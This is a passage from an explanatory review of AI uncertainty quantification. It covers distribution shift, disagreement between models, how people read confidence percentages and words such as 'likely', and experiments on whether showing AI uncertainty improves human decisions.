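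In medicine and other advisory work, the predictions can cause the shift. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a doctor proposes some diagnoses and an AI model removes some and adds others. Over time, doctors may learn which patients the model handles well and propose different diagnoses for them. The held-out cases, which predate this change, would then no longer represent new ones. In a conversation, the shift happens within a single case, because each answer affects the person's next message. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls calibration in advance infeasible for such conversations. Both papers offer methods that adapt as they go but need the true answer after every case.

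### Outcomes that come late or never

Stock price forecasts are unusual because they can be checked the next day. Fully testing a model that predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease takes ten years, and by then patients and treatments may have changed. If a chatbot tells someone that two medicines are safe together, its developer will probably never hear what happened.

Sometimes people learn the outcome only in the cases they acted on. The real records behind the ovarian cancer models of Barreñada and colleagues came from patients who had surgery, and 37% of the Leuven patients' tumours were malignant. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with tumours, operates on 200 and finds cancer in 74. If nobody follows up the other 800, the records alone would be consistent with an overall cancer rate anywhere from 7.4% to 87.4%. Doctors know enough to rule out the high end, but not from these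 records. The hospital could narrow the range by following a random sample of those 800. If it followed 60 and none had cancer, the rate among the 800 would be at most about 5%, with 95% confidence.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Imagine 100 patients who each have a 30% risk of a heart attack. Their doctors see the figure and give them a treatment that halves the risk, and 15 have a heart attack. The model now looks overconfident. If the developer corrects the figure to 15%, doctors might stop treating such patients, and the risk would go back to 30%. Before using such outcomes to check the model, the developer has to decide whether the figure should describe patients with treatment or without it.

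### One patient, many models

Even a hospital that learned every outcome could not settle the risk of a single patient. Consider 400 patients in four equal groups:

| | Large tumour | Small tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 30 cancers in 100 | 10 cancers in 100 |
| Younger | 10 cancers in 100 | 0 cancers in 100 |

A model that uses only age gives older patients a 20% chance of cancer and younger ones 5%. Another that uses only tumour size gives 20% for large tumours and 5% for small ones. Both are perfectly calibrated and equally good at separating cancers from harmless tumours. But for an older patient with a small tumour, the first model gives 20% and the second 5%. If doctors recommend surgery at 10% or above, the two models lead to opposite advice. A third model that uses both features would give this patient 10%, and a further blood test might change the figure again.

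This disagreement is large in practice. In the ovarian cancer study by Barreñada and colleagues, a patient's estimates spread over 39 percentage points on average. The researchers combined 33 ways of building a model with six ways of defining measurements or handling missing ones, and with data from three hospitals. They trained models for each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, then applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. Even for the patient on whom the models agreed most, the estimates spread over about 5 points. For some patients, all the models led to the same advice about surgery, but for at least one, they split almost evenly.

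These models were good on average, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some would have led to worse decisions than using no model. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from weak models that a careful hospital would reject. However, every model used the same six features, and the researchers think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty. Varying the features, as in the example with age and tumour size, could have widened the spread.

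Barreñada and colleagues think better decisions across a hospital's patients are reason enough to use such a model, even though another equally useful model would treat some of those patients differently. They want the estimates to inform a conversation between doctor and patient, not dictate the decision. They also recommend that hospitals monitor a model on their own patients and update it when necessary.

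### Answers that a computer can check

Some answers can be checked individually and right away. If a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step. The result applies to that one proof, regardless of the model's record on other problems or how unusual the question is. A program's test suite is also quick to run, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to test. A formal proof about the program can cover all possible inputs.

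The statement that the computer checked may still not be the one people meant. Khaitan and colleagues had to drop some open conjectures from their test because the statements were unclear or flawed. Everyday software has the same difficulty. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of names, along with a formal proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof checker would rightly accept the proof. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input, and only someone who knows what the program is for would notice that this was missing.

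## What do people take a confidence figure to mean?

Even if a chatbot's confidence figures are perfectly calibrated, many users take 85% to mean something other than the chance that the answer is right. If the chatbot uses words such as "likely" instead, users who agree that the word stands for a probability still disagree about which probability it is.

### Eight readers, one percentage

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, in March 2025. Each looked at phone mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a drug's side effects, in which one reply was marked as high confidence and the next as low confidence. The marker was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a label that expanded to show details, or wording such as "reliable sources agree".

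All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and one as a measure of how faithful the answer was to its source. Another assumed that a confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

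Each reading calls for different behavior. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a drug and gets an answer marked 85% confident. If the figure is the chance that the answer is right, about one such answer in seven is wrong, and the patient should check it. If it measures how faithfully the answer follows its source, the patient should ask whether the source is reliable, since a chatbot can copy an outdated web page perfectly. If it means the chatbot has already checked the answer, the patient doesn't need to check it again. This last reading is the riskiest, because a stated confidence of 85% doesn't mean that any person or program has looked the answer up.

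Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of how the system calculated it.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. For health questions, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot is not confident, compared with 42% for games and role-playing. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, so most users probably have little practice interpreting confidence figures.

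### A rating experiment with 5,151 people

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each, for at least 30 seconds. Each screenshot showed an answer to one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2-kilogram block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of the drug labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong answers advised watering the plant every day, gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or started the drug at 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

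The answer came in one of six versions:

- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same message in a more prominent chat bubble
- a figure of 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with confident or hedged wording in the answer

Chance decided which combination each person saw, so signs of high confidence were no more common on right answers than on wrong ones.

People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Among those who saw some sign of confidence, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the randomly assigned sign of confidence affected ratings as much as whether the answer was correct, though both effects were small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so if they were roughly normally distributed, a random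 person from the high-confidence group would give a higher rating than one from the low-confidence group only about 55% of the time.

The kind of indicator also mattered little. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but trust was initially highest with labels and lowest with percentages. The difference was only about a seventh of a standard deviation. Lower trust isn't necessarily worse, because many of the answers were wrong. People trusted the medical answers less than the others, and the signs of confidence seemed to have less effect on their trust in those answers.

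The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. Trust no longer differed by kind of indicator, but it was now nearly two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Chatbot users are rarely told whether an answer is right, so their first impression may be the only one they form.

After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Both averages combine right answers, which raised trust, with wrong ones, which lowered it much more. Trust fell most after confident wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks the expectation that the indicator created, and that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But people who saw high confidence also tended to start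 with more trust, so their trust had more room to fall. Lowering accurate figures to protect users' trust also makes them less well calibrated.

Participants rated screenshots, so they didn't have to act on the answers and couldn't click on a source. Each person saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether high confidence usually went with being right. The effect on what people do with a real chatbot could be larger or smaller. Participants also rated how accurate the answer was, rather than how likely it was to be right, so the ratings can't show what probability they took a figure of 85% to mean.

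### Guessing confidence from the answer itself

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence figure, so users have to judge them from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users do this. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

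In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance), while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error of their estimates was about 29 percentage points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better.

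The choice of questions may have increased that overestimate. The researchers picked questions from across the range of internal confidence, including many that the models found hard, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People who expected a more typical mix of questions would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, because both were measured on the same questions. The models are also several generations old, so the gap may be different today.

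In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the phrase. People's estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them judge. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, which is not a clear difference.

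The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To see what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues set two confidence thresholds and discarded every estimate for which the wording didn't fit. With thresholds of 40% and 70%, for example, they would keep an estimate for an answer with an internal confidence of 30% only if the participant had seen "I am not sure". For all three models, the calibration and discrimination of the remaining estimates were closer to the model's own. Participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

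This was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn to rely on the wording more. The result still shows that part of the gap comes from information the models have but their ordinary explanations leave out.

### Putting a number on "likely"

Three phrases can convey only three levels of confidence, and a larger vocabulary helps only if readers agree on what the words mean. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret such words in medical settings or whether they prefer numbers:

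| Word | Average reading | Averages in single studies | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The averages are in a sensible order, but each patient relies on their own interpretation. Someone who takes "rare" to mean 80% will be frightened by a warning that someone else ignores. Official definitions don't prevent such misreadings. In European drug leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, so the average reader overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

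Official bodies also define "likely" differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 55–80% in the standard for American intelligence reports. An 85% chance is therefore "likely" under the first three definitions but too high for the fourth.

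People also infer a probability from phrases that don't state one. In a survey reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median interpretation was 75% for "we believe" and 70% for "likely". Answers varied more for "we believe".

Each person may interpret a word like "likely" fairly consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes reviews suggesting that one reader might regularly take it to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. If so, a chatbot could in principle learn how each user interprets such words. But the same article cites studies in which a person's interpretation changed with the context. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* points out that readers don't always even rank the terms in the same order.

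Printing the number next to the word helps. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability that the authors might have meant. They compared each person's range with the official one:

overlap = width of the shared part / width from the lowest to the highest end of either range

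If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader gives 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. With words alone, the average overlap was 32%. It rose only to 39% with a link to a table of definitions, and to 40% with a definition that appeared when the reader pointed at the word. About half the people with these aids never used them. With the numbers in brackets right after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the overlap was 66%.

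Patients generally seem willing to see numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups for which Andreadis and colleagues found preference data, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

### The same words from a model

Even if readers agreed on what words like "possible" mean, a language model might use them differently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the answers with averages from older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and their answers agreed with people's on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

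If a model chooses words by the same scale, its readers will tend to underestimate the probability it means to convey. A patient who reads that side effects are "possible" or "unlikely" would worry too little about them, and one who reads the same about recovery would be too pessimistic. To test whether models use the same scale to turn numbers into words and words into numbers, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and separately asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is the error they would get by always answering 50, so their words convey very little about the original number.

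Rewording a positive statement as a negative one can also change its message. In the human averages, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, not 100, so for readers who apply those averages, "unlikely to fail" implies a chance of success 15 points higher than "likely to succeed" does. For the models, the difference is only about 4 points. A model that treats the two phrases as nearly equivalent and swaps them could noticeably change what its readers expect.

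A model's own opinion of a statement can also distort how it interprets a speaker's expression of uncertainty. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models how sure a speaker is when she "believes it is likely" that, for example, her boss has two pets. People's answers varied widely, while the models mostly gave a few typical ones. Seven of the ten models agreed with the most common human answers better than the average person did. The researchers then used statements that are plainly true or false, such as claims about capital cities. The six best models rated the speaker as less sure when the statement was false, even though her words were the same. The difference was 7 points on average and almost 50 for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference.

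This matters when a chatbot summarizes a source. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, in which scientists consider something "probable", and asked for headlines. For the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker headline doesn't reflect how sure the scientists in the passage were, though readers may be better off with it because the claim is false. It would mislead the interviewee who took confidence as faithfulness to the source. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may distinguish the two kinds of confidence more reliably.

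### Calibrated and still misleading

Calibration compares the displayed probability p with how often the answers are right. It leaves out r, the probability that a reader takes from the display. Suppose p is perfectly calibrated. By the same algebra as for a miscalibrated system, the expected Brier score of the reader's belief is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

so a misreading costs as much as an equally large error in the figure itself. Averaged over many readers, the first term becomes

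average of (r − p)² = (r̄ − p)² + variance of r

where r̄ is the average reading. A developer can choose words that the average reader understands correctly, which removes (r̄ − p)², but the variance remains. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers' best estimates had a standard deviation of 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". Even if the average reading were exactly right, disagreement of that size would cost as much as showing every reader a figure that was 13 or 21 points off.

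Yeh and colleagues account for this disagreement in their method for rewriting a model's hedges. They treat the confidence that a sentence conveys as a distribution of readings, with an average and a measure of how strongly readers agree. Their correction changes only the average, because outcomes can't show how much readers ought to agree. They estimate agreement for each hedging phrase by asking language models to play the readers. Models varied less than people in the study by Belem and colleagues, so this estimate could overstate how much readers agree.

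Giving confidence as a number removes most of the doubt about which probability the writer meant, but readers can still be unsure what it is a probability of. Some misreadings do limited harm. For example, a reader who adds five points to every figure can still tell which answers are safer. But suppose a system gives 100 answers at 85% confidence and 100 at 99%, and the figures are accurate, so 15 answers in the first group and one in the second are wrong. A reader who takes both figures to mean "already checked" would accept all 16 errors, while one who takes them as chances of being right could check only the first group and might catch 15.

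## Do people decide better when they see a model's uncertainty?

In most experiments, people who see how sure an AI system is make slightly better decisions than people who see only its answer, but in some they do no better. Even with the extra information, they often do worse than the AI alone, or than people who never saw the AI's answers.

A small calculation shows what an improvement depends on. Take the earlier example of a system that is right on 63 of the 70 answers it marks 90% and on 9 of the 30 it marks 30%. A user who accepts everything is right 72 times. If the user alone would get 60% of any of these questions right, it pays to accept the answers marked 90% and work out the other 30 alone, which gives 63 + 18 = 81 right answers. More generally, let wₖ be the share of answers at confidence level k, qₖ the share of those that are right, and hₖ the share that the user would get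 right by other means. The best accuracy the user can reach with the help of the figures is

Σ wₖ × max(qₖ, hₖ)

The confidence figures don't help the user decide if the AI is the better choice at every confidence level. This happens if the system shows 72% on every answer, or if the user finds the same 30 questions hard and gets only 30% of them right. But if the user can look answers up and be right 95% of the time, looking up just those 30 raises the total correct to about 91.

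Real users don't do this calculation, and they rarely know their own hₖ. The experiments show where their choices fall short of it.

### Following the AI more closely

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people read short descriptions of individuals and chose between two outcomes for each, such as whether a student would pass or fail. Each person judged 40 cases. One group saw only the descriptions, another also saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with its probability. The prediction raised accuracy by a little more than one standard deviation. The probability added about another quarter of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their choices also matched their accuracy best when they saw the probability.

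Conditions in this experiment were favourable. The researchers used the true answers to check the probabilities before showing them, which they stress is not a method for real use. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable the probabilities were.

The improvement probably came from people overruling the AI less often when it was right, rather than from spotting its mistakes. When there are two options, the AI picks the one it rates as more likely, so a calibrated probability for its choice is never below 50%. Someone with no extra information should therefore follow the AI every time, and these participants had exactly the same information as the AI. Only 2 of 150 people beat the AI when they saw its prediction alone, and 7 of 148 did when they also saw the probability.

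A similar pattern appears in an experiment with photographs. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people were asked to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures, choosing from six labels for each. They got 36% right on their own. They then saw the labels ranked by the AI, and about half of them also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label. Accuracy was 52% without the probabilities and 57% with them. Always choosing the AI's first label would have scored 59%. The standard deviation of people's scores was also lower with the probabilities (5 points rather than 9), as one would expect if more people were simply taking the top label.

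Users benefit from following a fairly good AI more consistently, but developers usually display uncertainty to help users notice the answers they shouldn't accept.

*Why not both?* (2025) examined more directly when people benefit. More than 100 people guessed whether someone earned over $100,000 a year, said how confident they were, and then saw an AI's prediction. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases that were easy for both people and the AI, hard for both, or hard for only one of them. Accuracy rose mainly when people were unsure and the AI was at least 80% confident (low hₖ and high qₖ in the formula). Showing the AI's probability was enough to improve accuracy, though adding an explanation of the prediction helped people understand the model better.

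People and an AI can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. *Why not both?* describes an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which this happened. The participants were about as accurate as the AI and could see its confidence.

### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges in a model's answers lead people to search the web rather than guess. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

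People who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges it was 67.9%, but that difference from unhedged answers was small enough to be due to chance. The group without the AI did best, at 74.2%, and took about 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for people who saw unhedged answers.

The next table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The figures are estimates from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

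| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

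People's accuracy fell from 64.7% without the AI to 33.0% when it gave a wrong answer with no hedge. Adding a first-person hedge to the wrong answer recovered more than half of that loss, but people still did about 13 points worse than without the AI. This is *overreliance*, accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better.

Much of the damage probably came from people searching the web less. People without the AI said they had based 93% of their answers on their own web searches, compared with 19% for people who saw plain AI answers. On doubtful answers, a first-person hedge raised the share only from 23% to 34%, so people still mostly didn't rely on the searches that had worked so well for the group without the AI.

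The hedges were assigned to answers at random, so they contained no information about which ones were wrong. They could still help because half the answers were wrong, and when errors are that common, almost any extra caution helps. With a more accurate system, the same hedges could do harm. In the table, an impersonal hedge improved accuracy by about 15 points on wrong answers but reduced it by about 12 points on right ones. If people reacted in the same way elsewhere, such a hedge would help only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers were wrong. For first-person hedges, which reduced accuracy less on right answers, the threshold would be about 26%. These estimates are rough, but they show why a system that is usually right can't improve decisions by hedging at random and needs to hedge mostly on its errors.

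Hedging can also cause the developer to lose users. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for plain answers.

### Highlighted words and scored steps

A long answer may have only one doubtful part, and marking that part could show people what to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, four of which a language model had answered correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A fourth saw the answer with red shading on the words to which the model had given a low probability. Everyone could click on links in the answer or search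 the web.

The red shading raised people's rate of agreement with the AI to 73.0%, from 67.4% without any sign of uncertainty. Agreement rose by about 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the extra agreement brought no benefit. It isn't clear why marking doubtful words would make an answer more convincing. Perhaps the unshaded words looked verified. A word's probability is also a poor guide to what needs checking, because it partly reflects the choice of wording.

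People who saw the diagram checked outside sources less often. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. People who saw it searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, which gives this explanation some support. But they weren't more accurate, and they didn't finish sooner. They seem to have replaced some of their outside checks with the model's own account of its reasoning, which could contain the same mistake as its answer.

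People's accuracy was 65.7% without any scores, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with a single score. These differences could easily be due to chance, but showing a single score or the diagram made people less confident in their own answers. The researchers deliberately used scores as good as current methods produce, including high confidence on some wrong answers. The experiment is therefore a fair test of these displays, but it doesn't show what accurate scores could achieve. Each display also used a different method to compute scores, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences in behavior.

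### High confidence on wrong answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of informative and misleading confidence labels on 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone. They then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. Half the advice was right. For eight puzzles, the labels were informative, with high confidence on right advice and low confidence on wrong advice. For seven, they were reversed. The other five had medium confidence.

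Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with reversed ones. Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but they varied the labels' discrimination.

Reversed labels led people to reject more right advice and accept more wrong advice than helpful labels did. For people who started with a wrong answer, an odds-based measure of how strongly they rejected right advice was 0.54 with helpful labels and 6.29 with reversed ones. A similar measure of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice was 0.14 with helpful labels and 0.46 with reversed ones.

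The low-confidence warnings probably contributed little to the 20-point gain. In a pilot study, people working without advice solved only about 26% of such puzzles, so someone who rejected bad advice usually had no right answer of their own. Most of the gain must then have come from good advice labeled high-confidence. Some of it may also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups of puzzles, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order.

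*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that people gained less accuracy from an overconfident AI than from a well-calibrated one, mainly because they accepted more of its wrong advice. An underconfident AI led them to ignore good advice, which also reduced their accuracy.

But accurate figures don't always produce the best decisions. Fregosi and colleagues point to a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which people were sometimes more accurate when an AI was made to look more confident than it was. Exaggerating confidence can help if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. It also makes the AI's errors more persuasive, and it requires the developer to show figures it knows are false.

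### Effects on people's own confidence

To choose well between their own answer and an AI's, people need a sense of how reliable each is, and working with an AI can disturb their sense of their own reliability. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict other people's incomes and rate their confidence in each prediction. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, then 40 alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's when they worked with it, and stayed there after the AI was gone.

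Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and knows it, then works with an AI that usually shows 90% confidence. If that person's confidence drifts up to 75% without any gain in skill, they will start to reject advice marked 70%, even though it is better than their own judgement. The drift could also help someone who was underconfident. Li and colleagues found that the drift was weaker when people learned right after each decision whether they had been correct.

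### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set lists possible answers and leaves the final choice to the person. Conformal sets vary in length, so a short one also indicates that the model's uncertainty is fairly low.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of such lists with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in online comments, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal lists. Within each task, the fixed and conformal lists contained the right answer about equally often, with rates between 92% and 98% across the tasks.

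People did better with the conformal lists than with the fixed ones on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length indicated how uncertain the model was. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two advantages, but the benefit was greatest when the list had only one answer.

Accuracy was lower when the model gave longer lists, but the length may not have been the cause, because people without any help also did worse on those cases. The same cases were hard for both the model and people, so when the model was uncertain, people's own judgement was often no better.

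In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the average list from 2.49 to 2.77 answers. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, compared with 55.4% for the fixed lists of three. The drop could be due to chance. For a list of any given length, people did about equally well in both versions, but the longer setting produced fewer lists with a single answer. The model's own first choice was right 67% of the time on this task, so people were much less accurate than the model even with the better lists. The same was true of the task with names. On the briefly shown photographs, people were more accurate than the model even without help. For the kinds of object in those photographs that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, the lists tended to make people less accurate than those working alone.

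Conformal lists did less well in an experiment with many more possible answers. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people label photographs from a collection with 1,000 categories. Some people saw no predictions, some saw the model's best guess or ten best guesses with probabilities, and others saw conformal lists. Conformal lists led to lower accuracy than the ranked guesses on ordinary photographs, but higher accuracy on photographs that the researchers had heavily distorted with effects such as blur, frost or snow.

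The contents of the lists help to explain this. For ordinary photographs, the ten best guesses included the right answer 98% of the time, while the researchers had set the conformal lists to include it 95% of the time. About one ordinary photograph in twenty had a conformal list of more than 100 labels. Distortion made the model's top guesses much less accurate, but the conformal lists became longer and still usually contained the right answer. The formal guarantee doesn't cover such a change in the photographs, so the conformal lists might not work as well with other kinds of distortion.

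A long list is more useful to a reader who can narrow it down. Ding and colleagues simulated two extreme users, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If a list has 40 entries and includes the right answer 95% of the time, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser about 2%. Real people fall somewhere in between. A doctor who can rule out diagnoses with a blood test may benefit from a list that would only confuse a patient.

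### Ranges, dot plots and sources of uncertainty

In a second experiment with 600 people and the same three kinds of prediction, Marusich and colleagues compared ways of showing uncertainty. People saw either a single probability or a spread of probabilities, displayed on either a dial with a needle or a dot plot. The dial showed the spread as a plain range, while the dot plot used clusters of dots to show which values were more common. The researchers expected the extra detail to help, but neither showing a spread nor changing the type of display made a noticeable difference to accuracy. With about 300 people on each side of each comparison, an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation would probably have shown up.

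The task may explain why the extra detail didn't help. When someone has to choose between pass and fail, the best choice depends only on which outcome is more likely, not on the spread around the probability. The spread matters more for quantities. A buyer deciding how much to offer for a house needs to know how far off the estimated price could be, and whether it is more likely to be too high or too low. Kim and colleagues recount an experiment on house prices in which dot plots made people slow down and think more analytically, which may or may not lead to better decisions.

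A display could also tell people why the model is uncertain. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. People relied on the AI less when its uncertainty was attributed to randomness in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) than when they saw no uncertainty, and the aleatoric explanation had the stronger effect. An ideal user might well respond more strongly to epistemic uncertainty, because they may be able to supply the knowledge the model lacks. If costs are largely random, the user's own prediction suffers from the same randomness, so rejecting the AI's gains little.

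### Professional work

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks online, often for about 20 minutes and a small payment. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical occupation so that people would not answer from their own knowledge. That makes sense for an experiment on reliance, but it leaves out the people whose knowledge could make a low-confidence warning most useful.

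Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, tested 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students. Participants saw an AI's diagnostic recommendations with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both the moderate and large amounts gave participants a more accurate picture of the system and reduced mental strain. The researchers linked these changes to better judgements about when to rely on the AI. The large amount didn't make the system seem more transparent, and the researchers recommend a moderate amount.

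The evidence for that recommendation is limited. If the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 34 people, and comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice the effect of showing a probability in Marusich and colleagues' first experiment. The link between understanding or strain and better reliance is also less certain than the effect of the display, because people were randomly assigned to displays but not to levels of understanding or strain.

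It's hard to predict whether professionals would benefit more or less than the public. When the AI is unsure, professionals are more likely than the public to do better than it, and they may be able to order a test or ask a colleague. But Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts lost accuracy by giving algorithms' advice too little weight. Such experts might use any sign of doubt as a reason to ignore good advice.

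When every participant sees the same eight questions, adding participants makes the comparison between displays more precise but doesn't show whether eight other questions would give the same result. The fixed answers in these experiments also differ from what professionals see. In both medical experiments with laypeople, half the answers shown were wrong. A professional who sees one wrong recommendation in 50 has less reason to be suspicious and may stop looking at the confidence figure. Researchers can't observe that habit forming in a single short session. The position paper *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* argues that designers should treat such habits as a central effect of an uncertainty display, because people settle over time on when to accept an answer and when to verify it.

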